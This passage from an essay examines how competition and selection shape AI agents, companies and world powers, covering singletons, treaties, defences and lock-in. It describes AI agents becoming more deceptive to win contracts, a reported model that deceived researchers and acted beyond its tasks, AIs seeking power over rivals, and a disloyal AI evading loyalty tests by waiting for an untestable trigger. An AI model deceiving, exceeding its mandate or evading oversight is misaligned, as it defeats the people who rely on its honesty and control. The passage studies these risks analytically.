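The firm using the model is the only party in this experiment that might lose a goal. If a firm wants to sell honestly but replaces its model with one that sells more, the new model may serve that aim less well. The firm may not notice, because it sees the sales but not the extra false claims. OpenAI had placed some limit on this kind of training. Its system rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through its service, but they met no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

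### Agents that rewrite their instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents bid for a contract. Each agent had a private description of what it could really do, and a client chose between them based on what they said. After a session, an agent reflected on how it went and rewrote its own instructions. The study covered six models and 50 scenarios, with GPT-4o as both the client and the auditor that looked for lies.

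When nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive, one rewrite raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48% and Qwen's from 8% to 44%. The share of statements containing something deceptive rose from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 68% for Qwen. But before any rewriting, each of the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of its sessions, so competition somewhat increased dishonesty that was already common.

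Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning a few agents who did something else could not spread through a population of deceivers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it had only one round of rewriting and no population for honest agents to enter. Agents told to become more honest also won often, and Gemini won every contract when told to do so. However, the auditor counted more separate deceptive claims from some of these agents than from agents given no such guidance, so it is unclear how honest they were.

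The agent kept its goal of winning the contract when it rewrote its own instructions, although the rewriting looks more like goal editing than anything in *Moloch's Bargain*. It changed its methods, and it became less honest because it had no strong goal of being honest.

### A market where agents go bankrupt

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to natural selection. The experimenters gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Every agent ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in its system prompt, the instructions it read before each problem. Agents that ran out of money left the market. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude rewrite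 its prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a new agent.

Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. The other did not fine wrong answers but charged one unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word), so an agent could use at most 100 tokens per answer without losing money. Agents in that market initially used an average of about 310 tokens per answer, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in five rounds.

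In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. This market didn't reward wrong answers, but it favored agents that wrote less, and those agents also reasoned less, which made their answers worse. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from one founder. Their prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

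None of the agents knew the rules of its market, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned this. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that the rewriting itself may have favoured longer and more careful prompts. If so, the market that charged for tokens overcame that tendency.

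This is loss of share, in the sense used for the earlier cases. No agent changed its instructions, but agents told to reason carefully went bankrupt, and agents told to be silent took their places. However, the instructions are goals only in a very weak sense, and the underlying model stayed the same throughout.

The result also complicates the comparison with dog breeding. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the market's rules, as a breeder might, but got a trait that no breeder would want. Customers who checked the answers would soon stop buying from the silent calculators, but customers often can't or don't check, and nearly everyone who runs AI has a reason to use fewer tokens. The dispute about which comparison fits better continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, where Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of "evolvable AI" and Boudry replied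 that AI is still domesticated.

Selection among agents doesn't always favour bad behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which ten generations of agents played a game about giving to one another. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those built on GPT-4o became less so, and those built on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable trend. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the changes came from the way agents wrote new strategies rather than from selection.

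### Companies that watch their rivals

AI companies are also agents with rivals, and many say they want to build AI safely as well as profitably. Several have published frameworks that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs, and some of these have allowed the company to weaken its safeguards in response to competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

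That reasoning is sound for some dangers. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from one unguarded model, a second one may not make much difference. But the reasoning fails when each model is a separate source of danger. Suppose every unguarded model has an independent 2% chance each year of escaping its company's control. The chance that at least one escapes in a given year is 2% with one model and about 9.6% with five, and the fifth model adds nearly as much risk as the first.

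A clause like this could spread one company's carelessness to the others. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of dropping their safeguards in a given year for reasons of their own. If they decide independently, an average of 0.25 companies drop them that year. If the other four follow as soon as one does, there is about a 23% chance that all five drop them, and the average rises to 1.13. The clause may also discourage companies from going first, since a company gains little by dropping safeguards if its rivals immediately do the same. But it would have to reduce each company's chance from 5% to about 1% to bring the average back to 0.25.

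OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer should help. If every company made that promise and kept it, none could be the first to lower its standards, and no two could take turns dropping below each other. This protection disappears if even one serious competitor makes no such promise, although the others would still have to stay somewhat above that competitor's level.

A company with such a clause may still care about safety. It may think that a careful company with no customers protects nobody, the same reasoning that leads the region to stop paying its poets in order to survive. The clause shows what the company is prepared to do under pressure, but we would learn how much pressure that takes only if the company used it.

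OpenAI held to its standards in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

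OpenAI held back even though it was releasing models quickly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. The decision is a counterexample to the idea that competition makes every company release whatever it has as soon as it can. It also fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI developers to breeders who discard an animal that bites.

But the cancellation can't show that OpenAI would put safety ahead of winning. A model that ignores instructions and opens applications without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers might have rejected it. Safety and profit may both have favored cancelling it, much as both give airlines reason to prevent crashes. OpenAI may also have given up little, since it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. And companies can keep cancellations secret, so nobody outside them can tell how often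 they hold back a model or release one despite similar doubts.

A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people, while a rival was already selling something similar. If a company kept refusing to release that model as its market share fell, that would be much better evidence that its goals could survive competition.

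## Ending the rivalry: a single world power, treaties or strong defences

A company that refuses to sell a dangerous model loses customers only if another company sells one. Similarly, the region that pays its poets and the settler who stops to build a library fall behind only because their rivals don't do the same. Bostrom concludes in his 2004 paper that only a singleton, a single power in control of the world, could remove this pressure for good.

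### Taxing the winners

Bostrom sees two ways to stop evolution from eliminating what people value. A society could prevent dangerous kinds of agent from appearing, but he doubts this would work, partly because some already exist. It could also change which traits selection rewards, as laws and customs already do by helping determine who prospers. He thinks it would be misleading to describe such a policy as helping the weak, since which agents are weak depends partly on the rules.

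The crudest option is to ban uploads from outsourcing parts of their minds, but a society that did this would lose the work that outsourcing does best. Bostrom thinks it would be more efficient to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their consciousness and hobbies.

Suppose a region contains outsourcers and poets, with 100 units of wealth each. The outsourcers' wealth grows by 4% a year and the poets' by 2%, so after 300 years the poets own only 0.3% of the total. Now suppose the region takes 1% of the outsourcers' wealth each year and gives it to the poets. Both groups' wealth then grows at about 3%, and the poets keep their half indefinitely. A ban on outsourcing that gave the poets all the outsourcers' wealth would eventually leave even the poets worse off. They would start with 200 units, but their wealth would grow at only 2%, and after 300 years they would have about a ninth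 of what the tax would have given them.

Bostrom would therefore ban only the most dangerous kinds of agent, such as those with values hostile to humans, rather than every agent that lacks the poets' qualities. Robots that own property but feel nothing, for example, could leave the poets with a smaller share of the world's wealth but more wealth in total.

The region falls behind if it has a neighbour where everyone outsources. The region grows at 3% a year and the neighbour at 4%, so if they start out equally rich, the region has only about 5% of their combined wealth after 300 years. The tax has stopped selection between poets and outsourcers inside the region, but selection between the two regions favours the one without poets. Merging with other regions doesn't help as long as an untaxed rival remains outside.

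A singleton that imposed the same tax would also grow at 3% instead of 4%, but it would have no rival to overtake it. That is Bostrom's whole argument, and it works if the policy slows growth year after year and the neighbours can turn their faster growth into power. Bostrom accepts that it fails if the poets make the region more productive. It is also much weaker if the poets need only a fixed sum, which a growing region can soon afford, or if a rich region can't harm a poorer neighbour.

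The singleton wouldn't have to run everyone's life. Bostrom suggests it could be a stable alliance of leading powers, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost undetectable. It could also let people experiment freely and step in only if something began to threaten its constitution.

### How farming replaced foraging

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is less sure that only a singleton would work. He names three things that could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but do harm in the long run. Independent powers could coordinate well enough to ban them together. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors.

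Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than foragers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen this, because early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody decided on it.

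The evidence on health mostly supports him. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found people becoming shorter in 14 separate analyses across several continents, although in some regions height stayed the same or rose. *Spread of the cycles* reports that early farming also often produced less food energy for the effort than foraging. But foraging becomes less rewarding as an area fills up, so a crowded group might sensibly have grown a few crops as well. Many groups may therefore have taken the early steps towards farming freely, even if nobody chose the eventual outcome.

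Assadi cites genetic research from 1991 as evidence that farmers displaced foragers, and newer studies of ancient DNA have strengthened the case that this happened in Europe. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated farmers and foragers moving, having children and learning from each other, then compared the results with the ancestry of 618 people from the period. The simulation matched the evidence only if fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming each year and the two groups rarely had children together. Farming meanwhile advanced about a kilometre a year.

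In Europe, then, farmers replaced foragers much more often than foragers took up farming, so the foragers mostly suffered a loss of share. In Anatolia, by contrast, local foragers took up farming themselves, and their descendants later carried it into Europe. But a forager who starts planting wheat has changed how she gets food, and may still want the same things as before.

In recent history, many societies have kept up practices that put them at a disadvantage, which seems to be evidence against Assadi's view. His example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects that this freedom won't last. Technology now changes too fast for selection to favour whatever works best at each stage, but if progress eventually slows, selection may have as long to act as it did on the foragers.

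### A lower bound

Assadi turns his three conditions into a simple calculation. If competition is sure to decide the future when all three are missing, then the chance that it does so is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each of these probabilities were one half, for example, their product would be 12.5%. Assadi's point is that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident about something, though he does not argue for particular numbers. If the three probabilities are equal, each must be below about 21.5% for the product to be below 1%, which means being nearly 80% sure that each condition is false. Someone who puts two of them at one half needs the third to be below 4%.

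The probabilities need to be conditional because the same cause could make several conditions fail. If powers can't form a world government because they can't verify one another's promises, they probably can't keep strong treaties either. Raising the middle factor from 0.5 to 0.8 to account for this raises the bound from 12.5% to 20%. But humanity might die out or lose control to AIs before competition has time to reshape it. If the chance of that is 20%, Assadi's correction reduces the original 12.5% to 10%.

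The result is a lower bound because a world government could exist and still do nothing about competition. If at least one condition holds in 87.5% of cases, but nobody uses it to address competition in a tenth of those cases, the result rises from 12.5% to about 21%.

The assumption that competition must decide the future if all three conditions fail is harder to accept. An agent whose goal needs only a fixed amount of wealth may keep that goal for a very long time among rivals, and settlers who want libraries can expand almost as fast as those who want only to expand. If competition would decide the future in only 60% of those cases, the 12.5% falls to 7.5%, which is still too high to ignore. Assadi's calculation is most useful as a list of what someone has to believe to be relaxed about competition.

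### What a treaty needs

In several of the earlier cases, a limit would have left all the rivals better off. The AIs that rewrite their goals could stop at p = 0.3, and the settlers could agree not to burn their galaxies. People sometimes keep such limits without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of fishing licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. Countries have also limited CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, without a world government.

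These examples are encouraging, but they are easy cases. A fisher who took somebody else's spot would probably be caught, and would gain little even if he weren't. Stopping a race between AIs or states is harder because cheating may be invisible and the prize for it may be enormous.

Deposits could help enforce treaties. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty hand over a large sum, which they lose if they break the rules. If a country gains 5 units by cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught, the deposit must be more than 25 units for the expected loss to exceed the gain. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the deposit must be more than 250 units. No deposit would deter a country that expected to rule the world by cheating, because it could then take its money back.

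Better inspection reduces the deposit that a treaty needs, but rivals often have good reasons to keep secrets. For example, a country that proves it could retaliate after a nuclear attack might give away where its missiles are. Assadi hopes that techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day let rivals disclose only what a bargain requires.

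The inspection tools themselves need checking. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Its 2015 task, about nuclear disarmament, was to write software that seemed to check whether an object was a real warhead but would also accept a fake, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program changed how much data it analysed during a real inspection, and accepted an object with very little nuclear material in it. Assadi uses this as a warning about "treaty bots", machines that rivals might build together to enforce an agreement. The warning also applies to AIs that rely on reading each other's programs.

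The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that countries with perfect information may still go to war if they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100 units, and both know that the stronger one would win a war 60% of the time. War would destroy 10 units, so the weaker country expects 0.4 × 90 = 36 from fighting and should accept 40 in a peaceful division. But if the extra land would raise the stronger country's chance of winning to 80%, it could soon demand 80 units. That would leave the weaker country with 20, so it does better to fight now. The two countries then expect 54 and 36 from war, when they would have had 60 and 40 if the stronger one could promise to respect the division.

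Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this by rewriting themselves so that they can't break their word. Assadi is unconvinced, because AIs that resemble today's may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains. He thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour openness over deception.

A treaty also needs parties who want the limit. Assadi thinks people's aims might become more compatible as they get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and seems less worth a war. They might also come to agree about morality, or find that many of their disagreements were really about facts. But he notes that valuing extra wealth less as one gets richer is a feature of present-day human psychology. It may not last, since a growing market tends to favour investors whose desire for more consumption fades more slowly. If selection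 has been producing agents with insatiable desires for centuries, few of them may be willing to sign a treaty that restrains them, which is a reason to make it early.

### When a treaty becomes a singleton

A treaty on CFCs is not a singleton, because it controls neither taxes nor territory and its members remain free to threaten one another. At the other extreme, Bostrom imagines a war in which agents can bind themselves to an alliance permanently, perhaps by altering their own motives and letting others scan their minds. Some poets might bargain for a place in the winning alliance, and they would be safe afterwards because no member could ever desert. He regards the result as a kind of singleton, reached by an indirect, wasteful and risky route.

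Most strong treaties would fall somewhere in between. Assadi says the boundary between a world government and a very strong treaty may be fuzzy, and gives the example of the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, when it is unclear whether the country was one state or many. A worldwide confederation of that kind could count as either.

Suppose the great powers agree to ban workers that have no conscious experience. They might then compete by making conscious workers work without rest, which would replace Bostrom's first bad scenario with his second. The powers could ban that too, but someone would soon find another way to compete. To keep up, they would need to make new rules that bind even the members who dislike them, and to stop anyone from leaving or building up a rival outside the alliance. An alliance that could do all of this would meet most of Bostrom's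 definition, even if it had no president or capital city.

The disagreement between Bostrom and Assadi about treaties is partly about words. A treaty can limit one dangerous practice without creating a singleton, and that may be enough if only a few practices matter. But a treaty that permanently stops selection in general probably has to become a singleton. Its members would then have to worry about what the alliance might do to them, as with any other world government.

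### Living behind strong defences

Defensive advantage is the real alternative to Bostrom's singleton because it works even if rival powers never agree on anything. Assadi's example is the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers took over most of the good land on the continents, but for thousands of years they couldn't sail to the most remote islands. The foragers there didn't need to match the farmers' numbers or make a treaty with them. Some still live by foraging today.

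Poor farmland seems to have given others a partial refuge. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, a 2026 study of DNA from 112 ancient people, looked at the wetlands and coasts of what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. In most of Europe, incoming farmers replaced 70–100% of the local ancestry. These wetlands didn't suit the newcomers' kind of farming, and people with about half their ancestry from foragers persisted there some 3,000 years longer than in most other regions. They had taken in women from farming communities and adopted some outside ideas. The refuge didn't last, and later migrants contributed most of the ancestry of the population that followed.

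Like the sea, weapons can protect a weak society. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. If every society could defend itself that well, a region could tax its outsourcers without much fear of its neighbours.

But the advantage has to last, and ships did eventually reach the Andamans. If each century brings a 5% chance of a weapon that defeats the best defences, those defences have about a 36% chance of lasting 2,000 years. In space, distance may protect societies for longer, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Until then, a society that counts on future safety may have to keep up with its rivals and postpone what it cares about, and Assadi isn't sure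 that people would be willing to wait.

Strong borders also protect only what lies inside them. Even if they kept out armies, faster-growing neighbours could still claim whatever nobody yet owned, and young people could still move to a richer country or adopt its ideas.

### Whether one power is likely

Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually. People have moved from bands of foragers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international institutions, and he sees a singleton as the natural end of this trend. Better surveillance and lie detection might help one form, though encryption could hinder it. Assadi accepts the trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

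A sudden burst of growth in one place could change that. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. If a country that already had 15% had a similar burst, it might reach 95%, unless other countries soon began growing as fast.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled the case of AIs that seek power. Let A be the time the leading AI needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, D the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and L how far the rival lags behind. The attack succeeds if

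A < L + D.

If the attack takes 30 days, the defence takes 20 and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader wins easily. If the rival is only 5 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and the attack fails. How long AIs take to become powerful doesn't matter in this model, because it delays the leader and the rival equally.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defences may well take longer to prepare than attacks, at least in cyberwarfare when neither side has invested much. That favours a single winner, but the leader has to beat every rival. If it has an independent 70% chance against each of five, it has only a 17% chance of beating them all. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may already be preparing an attack.

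Whether one AI could take over also depends on how fast it improves itself. An AI that doubles its abilities every week would be about 8,000 times as capable as a rival 13 weeks behind. If it doubles them every six months, the same lead makes it only 1.4 times as capable. When training each new model takes months and several developers are close together, it may be that none of them gets far enough ahead to take over before the others catch up.

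A small lead could still grow over decades if a larger power always grew faster, but its rivals can foresee this and join forces. A power with 30% of the world's resources may be able to defeat any one of seven rivals with 10% each, but not four or more of them together. This makes a lasting balance among several AIs quite plausible, and perhaps more likely than a quick victory by one. Those AIs might eventually end the stalemate by agreeing to divide everything in proportion to their strength. If they could enforce the division forever, they would have created a singleton even though none of them had defeated the others.

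### The price of trying

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that many powers would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single ruling AI would then have a 90% chance of not sharing them. With 50 such AIs, the chance that at least one shares them is over 99%, and people might bargain for protection as small countries do in alliances. They admit that this could go wrong if the AIs fought long wars in which humans were bystanders.

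However, the argument describes only the start of the competition. If the friendly AIs grow more slowly because they spend something on people, their share of all resources will shrink. A small but reliable share may still be better than a 10% chance of having everything for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, but it may be worse for someone who wants as much of the future as possible to go well. The case for many powers therefore depends, like Bostrom's argument, on how much more slowly the friendly agents grow.

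A single power would also remove some of the ways the world recovers from bad government. Bostrom observes that when one state ruins its economy, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this is possible if the whole world makes the same mistake. Caplan, quoted by Assadi, adds that a global tyranny could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it stay in power, because "avoid all change" is easier for rulers to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten them.

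A rough calculation shows how much neighbouring states could matter. Suppose that in any century a free state has a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 20% chance of ending, mostly because of pressure or example from abroad. In the long run, about a fifth of states will be tyrannies. A world state with the same 5% risk has a 64% chance of becoming a tyranny within 2,000 years, and it will remain one unless something inside it can end the tyranny. A good singleton could reduce the risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within its borders, as Bostrom suggests, but a bad one would have no reason to do so.

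Trying to create a singleton is dangerous in itself, especially if one country tries to do it by force while others can still fight back. Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote cooperation among many powers than a world government. Bostrom separates his theoretical argument from the question of what anyone should do now, and warns that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent.

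The attempt could also destroy the goals it was supposed to protect. If rivals believe that the first to gain control will keep it forever, they have the strongest reason to rush their upgrades. In the careful-or-hasty race, rushing left a 30% chance that the winner no longer had its original goal. Similarly, Assadi argues that if competition has already changed what the powerful want, a later chance to stop competing and choose the future will go to people, or machines, with the changed values.

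## What a single world power would leave in place

A power that came to control the world, by treaty or by force, might still not be a singleton. Bostrom's definition requires the ability to prevent any threat to the power's existence and supremacy, so a singleton has no serious rivals by definition. This doesn't show whether any actual government, alliance or machine would have that ability, or how long it would keep it.

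Taken literally, the definition may fit nothing. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) points out that some threats might destroy any agency, whatever it did. The most likely is the end of the universe. If the universe runs out of usable energy, for example, nothing in it will be able to process information, and no government can prevent that.

This objection is less serious for the question of competition than it sounds. If an agency chose to create a threat, that threat would not be inevitable for that agency, so no rival can be a threat of this kind. A power that ruled unchallenged until the stars burned out would have lost nothing to competitors. But the objection is a good reason to treat the ability as a matter of degree. A power with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control each century has a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only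 about a 37% chance of lasting a million.

A power might also not know whether it is a singleton, since undetected aliens could be within reach. Even a true singleton could stay supreme while its goals changed. So anyone who hopes that world control would protect a goal has to show both that the power could hold its position and that it would keep the same goals.

### How one power might last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that a single world power could keep its goals for a very long time. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper assumes that AGI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers then agreed to set up a permanent institution and gave it the means to defend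 itself, that institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper claims only that this is feasible, and says little about how likely anyone is to try.

Past regimes fell because foreigners invaded, rulers died, soldiers changed sides, or new technology favoured people with other values. A single world power would have no foreign states to invade it. AIs don't age, and an AI army that shares the world power's goal would have no reason to join a coup. New technology could still help a faction, but Finnveden and colleagues doubt that it could help a small faction enough to defeat a power that already controls nearly everything.

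The institution would first have to store its goal. Written constitutions leave a lot out, so one proposal is to store a whole mind, either a human upload or an AI that has spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Computers can detect and repair small errors in the file, and copies in many places protect it against larger accidents. If each of ten sites has an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, and the institution rebuilds any lost site from the others, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. The remaining dangers would be a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack.

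When a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the stored mind and consult it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which builds on this work, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this arrangement to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

Most of the institution's AIs would have to learn on the job, though, and learning might change what they want. The institution could reset each AI to an earlier, well-tested state as often as its work allowed. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and testers could put AIs through simulated crises to see whether they stayed loyal. A disloyal AI might pass these tests by waiting for a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues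 suggest extra supervision whenever an AI receives an input that nobody could have tested, along with tools for reading its thoughts.

A dominant institution has the great advantage of no rivals, so it doesn't have to do any of this quickly. In the self-improvement race, AIs skipped checks because a faster rival might win. A dominant institution could study one AI for years before using it. It could also settle for AIs about as capable as people, and forbid everyone else to build better ones.

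The institution would also have to watch everyone it didn't trust. In the most extreme version, a separate AI would watch each person. In 2022, renting computers roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Doing this for eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. If computing became 100 times cheaper, it would cost $7 trillion, which a much richer world could afford. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would be enough in practice, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

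They are confident that goals could be stored and rebels held off, but less sure that the AIs would stay loyal. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Their case is impressive, but they acknowledge that they can't identify and rule out every way a goal might drift.

### Eleven judges

To guard against drift, the institution could ask several AIs instead of one. Suppose that 11 AI judges, each with slightly different experience, decide whether a new policy fits the original goal, and that each has an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them are. The chance of that is the sum of

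C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k)

for k from 6 to 11, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. This comes to about 0.03%. A single judge would be wrong in one case out of ten, and the panel in about one out of 3,400.

Finnveden and colleagues say that a vote like this could eliminate drift that is "effectively random", but it wouldn't correct a mistake that all the judges share. Suppose each judge still errs 10% of the time, but half of these errors come from misleading arguments that fool every copy at once. The panel is then wrong about 5% of the time, nearly 170 times as often as before, and adding judges doesn't help. If drift has made each judge independently wrong 60% of the time, the panel is wrong more often than a single judge, about 75% of the time.

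Selection tends to produce errors that many judges share. Suppose the institution gives more work to AIs that finish more tasks, and AIs finish more tasks if they care a little about acquiring computers as an end in itself. Those AIs will do a growing share of the work in every office. If the institution then picks 11 of its AIs as judges, most of the judges may see nothing wrong with acquiring more computers.

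Consulting the stored original should catch this, because selection hasn't changed it. But the original has no information about the world it has to judge, so somebody has to describe that world to it. If all the AIs describing it share a bias, their descriptions probably will too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving each copy of the original a different summary and letting some copies help decide what others should be told. That seems a good precaution if at least some summaries are honest.

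### What the winner has become

Storing a goal preserves it as it was when it was stored. Assadi warns that competition may already have changed what the winner wants by then, in which case the winner will preserve its changed goals just as accurately.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* describes the history behind a space-faring civilisation as a series of contests in which the winner takes almost everything. Species compete for dominance, then firms compete in the economy, and eventually individuals compete for influence over superintelligent AIs. Each contest selects for certain traits in those left to shape the future.

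Repeated contests can make a rare trait almost universal among the winners. Suppose 1% of contenders are ruthless, and a ruthless contender is 20 times as likely to win as one who isn't. About 17% of the winners will then be ruthless. If those winners compete again under the same conditions, the figure rises to about 80%, and after a third contest to about 99%. This assumes that ruthlessness helps in every contest. If contenders need allies to win, and allies avoid ruthless partners, ruthlessness could instead become rarer with each contest.

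MacAskill thinks that someone who becomes a global dictator is more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator would also have little reason to reconsider their views, because nobody could make them answer an opposing argument.

The winner could make its position permanent in stages. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 5% per stage, the government has a 60% chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 5% and halves at each stage, the government has about a 90% chance of never losing power.

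Those first ten years could therefore matter a great deal. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government. It recommends that such a project start under a temporary arrangement that its members must renegotiate after some years. It also recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, because countries that expect somebody else to rule them might steal the AI, cut corners on safety or launch an attack.

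Victory does let the winner return to its earlier goal, if it stored that goal before the struggle. Bostrom's safety pacts and Shulman's saved copies offered little protection during competition because an agent that restored its earlier self could fall behind, but that risk disappears once no rivals remain.

By the usual argument for goal-content integrity, a power whose goals changed during the struggle for control would rather keep its new goals than restore the old ones. The restoration would have to happen automatically or be up to somebody whom the struggle had not changed, and the winner would have a strong reason to prevent it.

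### Competition inside the government

A world power has no equals, but the provinces, ministries and AI designs under it may still compete for votes, money and computers. *AGI and World Government* gives the example of digital citizens, who could multiply very quickly. If every citizen had one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could seize power. If a country with 1% of the voters doubled its population every month and the other countries didn't grow, it would have a majority after seven months.

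The report's remedy is to fix each country's share of the votes in advance. That would stop the takeover, but after seven months a citizen of the fast-growing country would have only 1/128 of the voting power of a citizen elsewhere, which might come to look very unfair. Fixed shares also wouldn't stop countries from gaining influence through wealth or persuasion.

Budgets can change a government more quietly. Suppose ten agencies start with equal budgets. Nine grow by 1% a year, while the security agency grows by 3% because it has learned that alarming reports bring in money. After 200 years it has about 85% of the total. The government is still an unchallenged singleton with the same constitution, but most of its money now goes to security, whatever the founders wanted, and their other aims get a smaller share.

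A singleton could correct this more easily than a region with hostile neighbours. It could return every agency to its original share once a decade, and no rival would profit from the disruption. But it would need officials who noticed the problem and weren't benefiting from it.

Millidge imagines a more drastic failure, which he calls mind cancer. In a large group of cooperating minds, a few might begin reproducing for their own benefit, as cancer cells do. Finnveden and colleagues consider a similar danger, a fault that nobody designed but that spreads among AIs like a virus. They think an institution could make this very unlikely, because accurate copying and frequent resets leave few differences among its AIs. Price's equation supports this view, since no trait can vary much with success among nearly identical AIs, and selection therefore changes them very little.

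However, Bostrom recommends a variety of societies as insurance, and that variety would give selection something to act on. So would the evolutionary methods that he thinks a superintelligent singleton might use to increase its internal diversity. A government could allow many kinds of society and still control how resources move among them, as the tax on outsourcers does. But it would have to keep doing this for as long as the societies differed, and each society would have a reason to lobby for better terms.

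### Distant colonies and aliens

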